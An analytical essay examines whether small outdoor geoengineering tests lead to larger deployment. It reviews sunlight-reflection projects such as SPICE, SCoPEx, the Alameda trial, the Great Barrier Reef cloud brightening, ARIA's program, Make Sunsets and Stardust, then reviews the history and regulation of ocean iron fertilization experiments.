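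Marine cloud brightening may have a clearer gap between tests and deployment. SilverLining's *A Framework for Sunlight Reflection Field Research* summarizes a plan by Sarah Doherty and colleagues for six stages of experiments, from following a salt plume for a few hundred meters to brightening clouds across an area about 100 km on each side. Even the largest experiment would not measurably affect regional weather or temperature. A detectable change in temperature would require spraying over vast areas for far longer.

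Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, doubt that a single threshold can separate "small" experiments from "large" ones. They describe fourteen plausible experiments across three techniques and find that many fall in a gray zone, where the scientific value is high but the rules are underdeveloped. They would judge experiments by intent and regulatory implications as well as scale.

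For stratospheric tests, limiting duration could help where limiting size is weak. A rule against releases in consecutive years would distinguish a single season's experiment from the start of a deployment, even if both used the same aircraft. But the rule would also reduce what researchers could learn. The roadmap describes the 25,000-tonne release as lasting one season, but Reflective's estimate that the release could remove up to two thirds of the uncertainty is based on repeating it over several years.

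## What followed field tests of sunlight reflection

Since 2008, at least ten projects have tried to reflect more sunlight outdoors or come close to trying, and none has led to deployment. This is weaker evidence against a slippery slope than it seems, because opponents stopped some of the tests to prevent deployment, and several of the others are only a few years old. Each team's next step is better evidence of whether its first test mattered.

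### Which tests meet opposition

Low, Baum and Sovacool (2022), in *Taking it outside*, screened 44 climate experiments that scientists or companies had announced or carried out since 1990, and studied 21 closely. Ten of these used crushed minerals to absorb carbon dioxide, four involved fertilizing the ocean, and seven concerned reflecting sunlight (three in the stratosphere, three in marine clouds and one on Arctic ice). For each, they looked at the original design and safeguards, how opposition arose, how the team responded, and what the case meant for later experiments.

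They found that an experiment's physical danger did not reliably predict opposition to it. Very few of the mineral experiments drew prominent criticism, and many of the teams running them promised benefits to farms, industry or local ecosystems. Stratospheric tests met the most resistance, although they would have released very little material or none. Environmental groups opposing one of these tests warned in a letter of "a slippery slope towards normalization and deployment."

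How a test was labelled also affected the response to it. In July 2011, a team led by the University of California San Diego completed E-PEACE, an experiment on particles and clouds off Monterey, California. The team presented it as ordinary atmospheric science, and no campaign group objected. Geoengineering researchers later complained that the team had escaped scrutiny by not mentioning geoengineering. An experiment of that size can inform either basic cloud science or cloud brightening.

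In 2008, Yuri Izrael, a senior Russian climate scientist who had lobbied Vladimir Putin to consider geoengineering, used army vehicles to release sulfate particles near the ground. This test had more of the features critics fear, because Izrael stated his aim openly, he had at least tacit state support, and no campaigners noticed until it was over. Yet no larger Russian test is publicly known to have followed. Researchers elsewhere quickly disowned the experiment.

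The 21 cases cannot show how often tests lead to larger ones, because Low and colleagues mostly chose experiments that had already caused controversy or that looked important in hindsight. They also set out to explain opposition to the experiments rather than growth in their scale.

### Three tests that ended early

In 2012, engineers at SPICE, a publicly funded British university project, planned to pump about 150 liters of water up a hose to an 18-meter balloon 1 km above the ground and spray it into the air. The water could not have affected the climate. The engineers wanted to learn how a much longer hose might carry particles to the stratosphere, so the test was more closely connected to deployment than an atmospheric chemistry experiment would be.

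The project had a stage gate, at which an independent panel would judge it against five technical and social criteria. The leaders canceled the test before the panel had finished. They explained that they had learned late in the process that people on the project had applied for a patent on part of the delivery system. The ETC Group, a campaign organization that led the opposition, takes credit for the cancellation, and both the patent application and the opposition may have contributed.

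The cancellation offers little evidence about whether stage gates work, because this one was never needed to block anything. But it does support the worry about vested interests, because someone had a possible financial stake in the equipment before any water was pumped through the hose.

Harvard's SCoPEx project had a more scientific purpose. Researchers proposed it in 2014 and funded it largely through foundations and philanthropists. According to SRM360's *SCoPEx*, they planned to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, from a balloon with propellers. The balloon would then measure how the particles spread, and the team would compare the results with computer simulations.

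The flight planned for 2021 in Kiruna, in northern Sweden, was meant only to test the balloon and its equipment and would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody could treat the flight "in isolation" from the project's wider intentions. It also complained that the team had reached no agreement with the Saami. Environmental groups also wrote to Swedish ministries.

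Accounts differ on who called off the flight. SRM360 says the Swedish government did, but Low and colleagues report that the team agreed to suspend it. The second account fits better with the fact that the researchers then kept looking for a Swedish organization to host public discussions. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without flying the experiment.

SCoPEx had an independent advisory committee, which recommended discussing the wider future of geoengineering with the public. The team found this too restrictive and preferred clear physical limits and a focus on local concerns. But a limit on how much material an experiment releases cannot address the slippery-slope objection, which is about the experiments that might follow.

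The third test involved marine clouds. Researchers at the University of Washington had planned a series of cloud-brightening experiments near Monterey, California, but for several years they lacked the money to begin. In early 2024, they fitted a decommissioned aircraft carrier in Alameda with equipment to spray salt particles over the water. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that the city council learned about the project from The New York Times. The council voted unanimously to stop it, and the university has not announced any further outdoor tests.

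Residents had raised possible health risks, and secrecy was another major complaint. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) quotes a speaker at the council meeting who said the organizers "went to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny." E-PEACE had gone ahead quietly off the same coast in 2011, but in 2024 secrecy helped end an experiment.

None of the teams behind SPICE, SCoPEx and Alameda has announced a larger test. Because their tests were canceled, these cases are evidence only about the chance of deployment without a test. Judging whether tests make deployment more likely also requires evidence about the chance of deployment after a test has gone ahead.

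### The trials that grew

Researchers led by Daniel Harrison of Southern Cross University want to brighten clouds above the Great Barrier Reef during marine heatwaves to cool the water and reduce coral bleaching. They began the research in 2016 and ran their first outdoor trial in 2020, spraying seawater from a vessel. The Australian government has been the main sponsor, through a A$150 million reef restoration program that also covers many other methods.

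The trials have continued, and larger ones are planned. SRM360's *ARIA-funded Outdoor Experiments* describes a plan for two or three ships to spray seawater into clouds over areas as large as 10 by 10 km. Aircraft, drones and satellites would measure how the clouds respond.

Several things made this easier. The team had a local purpose that most people support, complied with Australian environmental law and obtained the consent of the area's Indigenous custodian. It also avoided the word "geoengineering". Campaign groups objected only after the first trial.

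This is the clearest example of a small test being followed by a larger one, but the first trial may not have been the cause. Australia kept funding the work because it needed to protect its coral from bleaching, a reason unrelated to the test. The first trial probably still helped by showing that the equipment worked. If the sprayers had failed completely, the researchers would have had trouble justifying more ships.

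The trials are still far too small to cool the planet. The Centre for Climate Repair (2025), a research center in Cambridge, estimates that a global program would need 300,000 vessels like those on the reef, pumping a billion tonnes of seawater a year, to reflect about 1 watt of sunlight per square meter. That is 100,000 times as many vessels as a three-ship trial uses.

However, the project's purpose has already begun to widen. Its leaders presented it as reef protection, but it now has money from a British program on cooling the climate. The British program is also planning its own cloud experiment with a very similar method, and the two teams will share what they learn. The reef trials would make deployment more likely if a team with a different aim copied the sprayers, even if the reef project never grew to 300,000 ships.

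### Britain returns to outdoor tests

That program is Exploring Climate Cooling, run by the research agency ARIA. In spring 2025, ARIA announced £56.8 million for 22 projects. Most consist of computer modeling, laboratory work, observation of natural processes or research on ethics and governance. Five include outdoor experiments, and only one of those had begun with ARIA's money by August 2026.

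| Outdoor project | Planned size | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thickening Arctic sea ice, Canada | 0.1 square km, growing to between 0.5 and 1 | Began in January 2026 |
| Brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef | Two or three ships | Earlier trials complete, more planned |
| Spraying seawater in Britain | Bursts of 5 to 10 minutes at first | Not before 2028, and only with further funding |
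| Charging droplets in British fog | About the size of a football field | Equipment tests in winter 2026, experiment in winter 2027 if approved |
| Exposing mineral dust in the stratosphere | Milligrams, with nothing released | Early planning |

In winter, the ice project pumps seawater onto the surface of the ice, where it freezes. Thicker ice may last longer into summer and keep reflecting sunlight. *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASI)* (Symes, 2026) describes how the project won approval. Local communities gave their consent, and one of its two field teams obtained a permit to start work in Cambridge Bay, Nunavut. An independent committee then recommended funding but identified parts of the plan that needed strengthening, and ARIA's chief executive made the final decision.

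Like the reef trials, this project grew out of earlier, much smaller experiments. It may also grow tenfold if the communities continue to support it. In January, Symes described the research areas as "significantly less than 1km²", but ARIA now gives a range of up to 1 square kilometer. These may be two descriptions of the same plan, but any increase is worth explaining publicly, because many small increases could add up to a slippery slope. Even a full square kilometer would be a tiny part of Arctic sea ice, which covers millions of square kilometers at its smallest.

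ARIA requires the effects of every experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Sulfate stays in the stratosphere far longer than a day and nobody can collect it, so even a one-kilogram release there would probably break this rule. ARIA could not fund Reflective's proposed 10-tonne plume test without changing the rule.

The agency presents its work as preparation for a decision that could go either way. But ARIA's *Who decides?* (November 2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who would make that decision or on what terms. Governments might therefore learn that a technique works before they have a way to jointly reject it.

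### Did SPICE lead to ARIA's program?

Writing in Issues in Science and Technology in 2021, the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky and the geoengineering researcher Andy Parker used Britain as evidence against the slippery-slope argument. They argued that few governments were better informed about reflecting sunlight. The Royal Society had recommended £100 million of British research in 2009, a parliamentary committee had held an inquiry, and the government had paid for three projects. They added that Conservative-led governments might be expected to prefer engineering to regulation. Yet the projects ended in 2014, and nobody had renewed them.

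Four years later, Britain decided to fund outdoor tests, with a total budget a little over half of what the Royal Society had proposed. Bodansky and Parker were right about the 2010s, but the period was too short to rule out a gradual move from tests to deployment. They acknowledged that they didn't know what Britain would otherwise have done about emissions, and the same uncertainty applies to their claim about the slippery slope.

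Their example, Britain in the 2010s, also provides little evidence about outdoor tests, because Britain had a research program but the SPICE field test was canceled. It could show that desk research need not lead to deployment, but not what would have followed a successful flight.

SPICE might still have influenced ARIA through its people, its equipment or its rules. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, now leads an ARIA project, but it involves flying drones through volcanic eruptions and releases no reflective material. None of the five outdoor experiments uses a hose to the stratosphere. The connection through rules is stronger. Specialists in technology governance used SPICE to develop an influential framework for responsible research, and ARIA now requires public engagement and independent review before each experiment. It also requires its researchers to share patents free of charge for research,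 which addresses part of the problem that helped to end SPICE.

Institutional momentum depends on continuing staff and budgets, so it is hard to explain the eleven-year gap that way. A much simpler explanation is that both the climate and the politics had changed. ARIA justifies its program by citing the slow pace of emission cuts and a forecast of at least 2.8 °C of warming. That forecast cannot be the whole reason, since projections under existing policies were no lower in 2012. But by 2025 the world was much closer to 1.5 °C of warming, and many more people had experienced extreme heat.

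ARIA gives another reason, which is more troubling for defenders of small tests. It says the field has attracted venture capital and new companies, so the public needs evidence from researchers with no profit motive. If ARIA didn't add this reason later, then private activity helped bring a government in. That would fit the second half of the slippery-slope claim, that one actor's work draws in others, although the government came in to check the companies' claims rather than to copy them.

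SPICE probably had little effect on whether Britain funded outdoor tests and more effect on the conditions it set for them. ARIA's internal papers from when it chose the topic could change that judgment, particularly if they cite SPICE as a reason to try again.

### A company that kept launching

Companies are a good test of the claim that vested interests will form, because their investors expect to profit from deployment. The American start-up Make Sunsets began releasing balloons containing sulfur dioxide in Mexico in 2022. Venture capital and sales of cooling credits pay for the launches.

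Mexico announced a ban after a second round of launches in 2023, and the company moved to Nevada and California. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities in April 2025, but Poulin records that it was still launching in February 2026. That month, DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026) reported the company's own count of 213 balloons.

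Make Sunsets continued despite a hostile government and a federal inquiry, as a critic would expect of a company with something to sell, but it has hardly grown. In about three years it had released 0.1 tons, one hundred-millionth of what 1 °C of cooling would require in a single year. Its customers have not paid for anything larger, and Kloosterman (2026) reported this week in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that the company has 13 months of cash left.

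The company's balloons prompted Mexico's announcement and gave opponents an example of irresponsible behavior. Many geoengineering researchers also criticize the company because they think it discredits their work. So far, its main effect has probably been to make outdoor tests harder for others, though it also contributed to the private activity that ARIA cited as a reason for public research.

### A larger interest without a release

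Stardust Solutions is a more serious example. The company is based near Tel Aviv, registered in the United States and led by two nuclear physicists who had worked for the Israeli government. It wants governments to pay it to make reflective particles, spread them in the stratosphere and monitor the results. *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) reports that Stardust's second funding round brought the total it has raised to $75 million. The investors include Lowercarbon Capital, an American climate fund, and the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family.

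Stardust's $75 million and ARIA's roughly $78 million program together equal about one and a half times what the whole field received between 2008 and 2021, by Clark's count. In *geoengineering the stratosphere*, an update from the critical website Geoengineering Monitor, Chalmin estimates that funding for reflecting sunlight almost tripled in 2025. No successful outdoor test set off this increase, because the stratospheric field had not had one.

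Stardust's possible earnings are large enough to affect its behavior. A 2023 presentation for investors described full global deployment as early as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). But in October 2025 its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, still expected the technology to be ready by the end of the decade (Meyer, 2025, *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*). Yedvab says only governments should decide whether to use it.

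Politico's *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* reported in late 2025 that a law firm had been approaching American legislators for Stardust without public disclosure. The company says it was informing policymakers about its work and the need for proper oversight. It could have been seeking both oversight and business, because a firm that hopes for government contracts needs rules under which a government could sign one.

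In April 2026, the startup published its own safety principles, which include using materials that are safe for people and the environment, building systems that governments can scale up or down, and monitoring the particles precisely. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) describes the principles as a voluntary code. Talati, who runs an organization that promotes public deliberation on geoengineering, objected that companies "cannot create their own principles and then applaud themselves for following them."

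Some people who favor research also criticized Stardust. Marianna Linz, head of research at Reflective, found many of the principles reasonable but said the company was violating its own commitment to transparency. Janos Pasztor, a former climate diplomat who wrote a 2024 report on the company's governance, asked how it would put the principles into practice. SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* reports their comments and Yedvab's promise to publish the science within months.

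Stardust published its papers in May. Its main particle is a sphere of amorphous silica half a micron wide, and a second design has a core of calcium carbonate. One paper is about producing the silica on an industrial scale. According to the abstracts collected in *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle* (Geoengineering News, 2026), manufacturers could increase production from 100 tonnes a year to 250,000 in about five years, and to a million within another two. At the estimated $5 per kilogram, a million tonnes would cost $5 billion.

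Another of the papers calls deployment "premature" and proposes developing the technology in phases, starting at scales far below actual use. Studying a factory before anyone needs it is consistent with that position. But the factory study does show that a company can plan the final steps of a deployment before it begins any outdoor work.

### What Stardust has tested outdoors

Reports about Stardust's outdoor tests are confusing because the company and its observers define such tests differently. In the 2023 presentation, Stardust told investors that it had already carried out low-altitude experiments with "test particles". The company later told SRM360 that these were checks of measuring equipment, using commercial materials such as the white smoke from air shows. In a statement to Undark, reported on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists website, Yedvab said the company had made "a few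 outdoor aerial checks" but had not yet performed any outdoor experiments with its particles in the stratosphere.

In October 2025, Yedvab announced a different kind of test. A modified plane would fly at about 18 km, suck in stratospheric air and expose the particles to it inside the aircraft, without releasing them. The flights could begin in April 2026. Yedvab said the company had raised only enough money for this first stage of stratospheric testing.

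By February 2026, he was telling DW that there would be no outdoor testing for now. In April, Linz still referred to tests "supposedly beginning this month", apparently relying on the earlier timetable. SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in its list of outdoor experiments, cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for any. Stardust has most likely tested equipment outdoors with ordinary smoke, never released its own particle in the stratosphere, and postponed or dropped the contained flights.

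A vested interest has therefore formed, as Jamieson and Hamilton predicted, but without the kind of test people are arguing about. Bruggink, Low and colleagues, who support an international agreement not to use the technology, ask in *Solar geoengineering for profit* why advocates of geoengineering were surprised by Stardust. Their question is reasonable if it is about research in general, since years of published studies made the idea credible to investors. Stardust's example gives much less reason to refuse another one-kilogram balloon test, because the company raised its money without one.

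Scientists have not united to lobby for Stardust either. David Keith, who helped lead SCoPEx, told DW that he was skeptical of private money in a field that depends on trust. The climate economist Gernot Wagner said investors should not have funded the company. The interest group Jamieson described may still emerge, but its likely members disagree about who should develop the technology.

Stardust's influence may grow in less obvious ways. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (December 3, 2026), Kushnir and three co-authors, including Stardust's co-founder Amyad Spector, argued that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools any decision would need. They may be right, since a particle with an identifying signature is easier to trace than sulfate. The argument would also give governments a reason to work with particles like Stardust's before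 deciding whether to use any.

### Momentum at Reykjavik

In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Iceland for the first Global Risk and Stabilization Summit. Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), a program of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, hosted it. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that was starting to organize openly, though few scientists had dared to discuss it a few years earlier. ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* lists scientists, funders, entrepreneurs, policymakers and Indigenous leaders among the invitees.

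The organizers hoped to increase the field's funding and workforce by "orders of magnitude" by 2035, according to the description quoted in SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*. *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, an account by Talati's organization, DSG, reports "a palpable sense of momentum, both promising and concerning", and pressure from some participants to move faster with fewer constraints. Only a small share of those present were from the Global South.

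In *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*, ARC's leaders Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026) say they want philanthropists to pay for work that takes ideas from the laboratory to field-ready prototypes. They expect larger foundations to follow, and governments eventually to provide "the resources and authority that deployment would require." They say that each program should pass through stage gates and that the purpose is to give society options it may never need.

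This closely matches the mechanism critics describe, except that its supporters consider it desirable. But it is a statement of intent, not evidence that prototypes have this effect. ARC's leaders also give reasons for the field's growth that are unrelated to tests. Joshua Elliott, who directs ARC, told Heatmap News that existing climate policy had clearly failed and called Donald Trump's second election "a nail in the coffin." The United Nations had recently acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5 °C.

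Until now, money and organizations have mostly come before successful tests, but that order could change. If ARC's plan works, many more people in the field will be ready to use the next successful test. The same ten-tonne release could then do more to bring about a larger one than it would have in 2012, when no company was waiting to buy SPICE's results.

### Counting the cases

The table compares ten projects whose outdoor history or plans are clear enough. They include the Arctic Ice Project, an American effort to spread tiny reflective glass spheres on ice, and the British balloon that released 400 grams of sulfur dioxide in 2022. ARIA says other people developed that balloon project before its own program began. The table omits Stardust, which has not tested its particle outdoors, and the three ARIA projects still in planning.

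| Project | Went ahead? | What came next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izrael, Russia, 2008 | Yes | No larger test known | Unclear |
| E-PEACE, California, 2011 | Yes | Ended | Complete as a scientific study |
| SPICE, Britain, 2012 | No | Ended | Patent conflict, opposition |
| Arctic Ice Project, from 2017 | Yes | Expansion stalled | Pandemic |
| Great Barrier Reef, from 2020 | Yes | Grew | Coral bleaching, public money, local consent |
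| SCoPEx, Sweden, 2021 | No | Ended in 2024 | Indigenous and environmental opposition |
| British balloon, 2022 | Yes | No larger test known | Unclear |
| Make Sunsets, from 2022 | Yes | Continued at about the same size | Investors and some customers, but little demand |
| Alameda, 2024 | Halted | Ended | City council vote |
| Arctic ice thickening, Canada, from 2026 | Yes | Grew from smaller trials | ARIA's money, local consent |

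Two projects grew, one continued at about the same size, and seven stopped or stalled. Both projects that grew offered a local benefit and had the consent of local people. Neither put anything in the stratosphere, where a single actor could most easily cool the whole planet. No stratospheric project has yet gone from a small release to a substantially larger one.

Both projects that grew were among the seven that went ahead without being halted, which might suggest that permission leads to growth. But with so few cases, chance could easily produce this pattern. If growth had nothing to do with whether a test went ahead, the probability that both growing projects would be among those seven is

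7/10 × 6/9 ≈ 47%

Local support could also explain both facts, because it makes it easier to get permission for the first test and for the next one.

The absence of any deployment proves even less. If each test independently had a 26% chance of leading to deployment, ten tests would still produce none about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten tests without a deployment therefore do not comfortably rule out a chance as high as one in four, and a much lower chance would be enough to worry everyone in this debate. Deployment might also take decades to follow a test, which further weakens the evidence.

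Opponents who feared that small tests would lead to larger ones helped to stop three of the ten projects. Defenders cannot count those three as evidence that tests don't naturally escalate, because the projects might have grown if nobody had opposed them.

Secrecy makes the count less reliable, and the error could go either way. Stardust required scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its technology, and its early equipment checks became public only through a leaked or shared investor presentation. Other companies or governments may have expanded their tests in secret. Teams also abandon plans they never announced, and those are missing from the record too. Tests that caused public fights are the easiest to find, which probably makes cancellation look more common than it is.

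### Where canceled work goes

Refusing a test reduces the chance of deployment only if the work does not continue somewhere else. The clearest example is Make Sunsets, which moved to the United States after Mexico objected. Alameda's refusal ended one American experiment, but Australian researchers are still testing sprayers and a British team hopes to begin in 2028. A future deployment could use their results just as well as results from California.

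Displacement could make matters worse if it moved research from universities to companies. SCoPEx had an advisory committee and planned to publish its results, whereas Stardust kept its particle secret for about three years. The timing is consistent with such a shift, since the Swedish flight did not go ahead in 2021 and Stardust began raising money in 2023. Someone who blames Harvard's opponents for Stardust could say that they blocked the more open research and left only private work.

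There is little evidence for this so far. Stardust's founders came from Israeli government laboratories, not from the Harvard team, and Keith has criticized the company. Its investors were betting that governments would one day be desperate enough to pay for cooling, and that bet would have looked attractive whether or not SCoPEx had flown its balloon over Kiruna. A successful SCoPEx flight might even have helped Stardust raise money sooner, because one of Stardust's particles has a core of calcium carbonate, which Harvard wanted to test.

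## What followed the ocean iron experiments

Ocean iron fertilization has a much longer record of outdoor tests than sunlight reflection does. Scientists carried out 13 large experiments between 1993 and 2009, companies also released iron, and governments wrote rules to restrain both. Nobody has deployed the technique. Supporters and critics of small tests can both cite this history as evidence.

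### Thirteen experiments in sixteen years

In 1988 the American oceanographer John Martin joked to an audience that he could start an ice age with half a tanker of iron. He thought that a shortage of iron explained why some waters had few plankton despite plenty of other nutrients. Ice cores also showed that the air had held less carbon dioxide when more dust was blowing. Dust contains iron, so he suggested that it had fertilized the ocean during the last ice age. If he was right, people might one day do the same on purpose.

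Martin's team added iron to bottles of seawater on the deck of a ship, and the plankton grew. But the bottles left out most of the animals that eat plankton, so the hypothesis needed a test in open water. Martin died before his colleagues ran the first one, IronEx I, in October 1993. They added 450 kg of iron to 64 square km of the equatorial Pacific. The plankton bloomed, but the patch then slid under a layer of lighter water. IronEx II produced a larger bloom in 1995, and the team proposed that the next test be in the Southern Ocean, which has most of the world's iron-poor water.

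Strong, Cullen and Chisholm (2009) describe in *Ocean Fertilization* how researchers, having shown that iron made plankton grow, began to ask how much of the plankton's carbon sank. Their papers increasingly used the term "carbon sequestration" instead of "carbon export", a shift toward the language of climate policy. The researchers also wanted longer experiments and larger patches, because blooms take weeks to die and sink.

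The averages below use the figures for each experiment in Yoon, Yoo and colleagues' *Ocean iron fertilization experiments* (2018).

| Years | Experiments | Average iron added | Average patch | Longest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | 2 | 0.45 tonnes | 68 square km | 17 days |
| 1999–2001 | 3 | 1.5 tonnes | 60 square km | 23 days |
| 2002 | 3 | 1.2 tonnes | 176 square km | 40 days |
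| 2004 | 4 | 1.6 tonnes | 73 square km | 39 days |
| 2009 | 1 | 4 tonnes | 300 square km | 40 days |

From the first experiment to the last, the mass of iron grew ninefold and the area almost fivefold. The growth was uneven, and one of the 2004 experiments used almost the same amount of iron as IronEx I on a patch of the same size. Even at the average growth rate of those sixteen years, it would have taken about another century to reach the 8.1 million tons that one entrepreneur thought would stop global warming.

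### One success or five

Yoon and colleagues find that only one of the 13 experiments, EIFEX in the Southern Ocean in 2004, sent significantly more carbon into deep water. In *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials* (2026), Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues count at least five in which carbon sank out of the upper ocean.

These counts differ mainly because they use different depths. Yoon and colleagues count only carbon that sinks too deep for winter storms to mix it back to the surface. The count of five includes carbon that sank a much shorter distance. Depth matters because only about 10% of sinking carbon in the open ocean typically reaches 500 to 1,000 meters, deep enough for long-term storage, although the share can be five times higher after some blooms.

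The results also depend on how well each team measured the sinking of its bloom. Buesseler and colleagues say only EIFEX used adequate methods at great depth, lowering optical instruments to 3,000 meters. Several other teams left before their blooms had finished sinking. The record is therefore closer to one success in a single adequate attempt than to one in thirteen.

But some of the disappointing results were real. In a 2002 experiment in the Gulf of Alaska, the team watched the bloom decline, and only 8% of the carbon it had taken up sank below 120 meters. In the 2009 LOHAFEX experiment, small animals ate much of the bloom and almost no carbon sank.

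Another difference between accounts comes from when they were written. Strong and colleagues could list EIFEX's large carbon export only as an unpublished claim, because the full result was not published until 2012.

### Companies follow the scientists

Press interest began before any field test. The Washington Post ran an article in 1990 on using iron against the greenhouse effect. A year later, a society of aquatic scientists urged governments not to treat iron fertilization as a reason to relax emission cuts.

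The first ocean fertilization company came after IronEx I. In 1994 Michael Markels, a former head of an engineering firm, applied for a patent on fertilizing the ocean to produce more seafood, citing the experiment's results. In 1998 his company, Ocean Farming, fertilized two patches of 9 square km in the Gulf of Mexico. The blooms were smaller than it had hoped, probably because the water lacked phosphorus. The company then reportedly leased 800,000 square miles of ocean from the Marshall Islands, but never fertilized any of it.

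Markels next founded GreenSea Venture to sell carbon credits. In 2001 he and Richard Barber, an oceanographer from the IronEx team, announced a demonstration covering 5,000 square miles (about 13,000 square km). They cited the two IronEx experiments, a separate one in the Southern Ocean, and Ocean Farming's own releases, none of which had shown any carbon sinking. They promised to store carbon dioxide for $2 a ton, including profit. This demonstration never took place either. A rival, Ocean Carbon Sciences, pledged C$325,000 toward the Gulf of Alaska experiment but failed to pay.

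In 2002 the Californian entrepreneur Russ George and his organization, Planktos, spread paint pigment containing iron along 50 km of the Pacific from a yacht owned by the singer Neil Young. George said the bloom had offset the carbon footprint of his home town, but published no results. In 2007 Planktos bought a retired research ship and announced plans to release iron over 10,000 square km near the Galápagos Islands. The largest patch that scientists had fertilized by then was 225 square km.

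Environmental groups protested, and one threatened to block the ship. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would not allow the release from a ship flying an American flag, and Planktos apparently replied that it would use another flag. Spain then refused the ship entry to a port in the Canary Islands. Investors pulled out, and in early 2008 Planktos suspended its operations before beginning the release.

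George returned in 2012 as chief scientist of the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company set up by the village of Old Massett in British Columbia. That July the company spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulfate in the Pacific west of the Haida Gwaii islands, hoping to feed young salmon and sell carbon credits. This was probably about five times as much iron as scientists had used in LOHAFEX. The public learned of the release in October. Canadian officials searched the company's offices the following year, the company parted with George, and it made no second release.

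The 2008 eruption of Kasatochi, a volcano in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, may have influenced the 2012 project as much as any experiment did. It dropped iron-rich ash on the North Pacific, causing a huge bloom. Some scientists thought the bloom had helped salmon, though others later disputed this. People who wanted more salmon would have had that example even if nobody had run an iron experiment.

Strong and colleagues see a repeated cycle in the years up to 2009. Scientists run an experiment, journalists and entrepreneurs exaggerate what it means for the climate, and other scientists urge caution and call for more research, which leads to another experiment. They complain that disappointing results did little to slow the cycle. Two of the three researchers had publicly opposed commercial fertilization since 2001, so they were not neutral. The order of events alone also does not show that one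 caused the next.

However, the patent application and GreenSea's proposal each cite a field test to justify a company's plans. The history of sunlight reflection includes no such documents. The experiments did more to make these companies credible than to guide their plans. For example, Markels proposed to fertilize the Gulf Stream, which lacks the unused nutrients that made iron effective in IronEx I.

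### Rules and the LOHAFEX dispute

Planktos's plan prompted governments to act. In 2007 the parties to the London Convention, the treaty on dumping waste at sea, declared that ocean fertilization fell within their remit. In May 2008 the parties to the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity asked all governments to prevent it until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small scientific studies in coastal waters, provided that nobody used them to sell carbon credits. Many people call this decision a moratorium, but it is a request and not a binding ban. (The parties extended it to geoengineering in general in 2010.)

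The exception was badly designed because it allowed experiments only in coastal waters, most of which already have enough iron. It ruled out experiments in the places where they could provide the scientific basis the parties wanted.

The problem became clear within months, during the LOHAFEX experiment. In January 2009 the German research ministry suspended the experiment while a German research ship was carrying Indian and German scientists to the Southern Ocean site. The ETC Group, which later campaigned against SPICE, said the experiment violated the moratorium. The director of the institute sponsoring the voyage replied that the institute did not want to prepare the way for commercial use. To satisfy the coastal rule, the scientists argued that iron would stimulate "coastal species" of plankton in the open ocean. The ministry let them continue after reviewing several environmental assessments.

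The parties to the London Convention had meanwhile agreed, in October 2008, to allow only "legitimate scientific research", wherever it took place. This made purpose matter more than location, but it was still hard to define what counted as small. UNESCO's oceanographic commission proposed a limit of 200 by 200 km. On size alone, that would have allowed the Planktos release, which was a quarter as large.

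In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a stricter agreement meant to replace the convention, adopted an amendment that would make the 2008 policy binding. It would prohibit ocean fertilization except for research with a permit. The amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the protocol's parties accept it, and by 2025 only about half a dozen of more than fifty had done so. It was therefore not in force, although some news reports call it a ban. Even if it took effect, it would not bind the United States, which has not ratified the protocol.

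For now, regulators have a non-binding assessment framework for deciding what counts as legitimate research. *International Governance of Ocean Iron Fertilization Research* (Murthy and Webb, 2026) shows how a national regulator could apply it to the next proposed trials. Neither the framework nor the amendment would stop scientists from running progressively larger experiments if each one met the research criteria.

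### Did research or regulation stop it?

Bodansky and Parker (2021) say that field experiments cast doubt on ocean iron fertilization and raised concerns about side effects. Later major policy reports were less favorable to it, and funders turned to other ways of removing carbon. Bodansky and Parker cite a study of experts who favor using several carbon removal methods, fewer than 10% of whom wanted to include iron fertilization. They argue that without the experiments, nobody would have tested the claims made for it, and a desperate government might have tried it on a large scale. This case is stronger than their argument about British climate policy, which looks weaker now that Britain is funding outdoor tests.

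This explains why governments lost interest and why LOHAFEX was so discouraging. India's National Institute of Oceanography said the results had "dampened the hopes" of using iron in the Southern Ocean against climate change.

But policymakers could have learned about the limits of iron fertilization without field tests. Computer models had raised doubts before the first one. In 1991 Sarmiento and Orr calculated that fertilizing the entire Southern Ocean for a century would offset only about a fifth of human emissions, even if plankton used every available nutrient. In a 2008 model, the maximum was about 11% of emissions, and only for a year or two.

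Bodansky and Parker's account also doesn't easily explain why no new experiment followed EIFEX, whose result, published in 2012, was the best evidence so far that iron could send carbon to the deep sea. If poor results had been the main obstacle, someone should have tried to repeat that success. Yoon and colleagues instead attribute the lack of new experiments to research institutions' fear of bad publicity.

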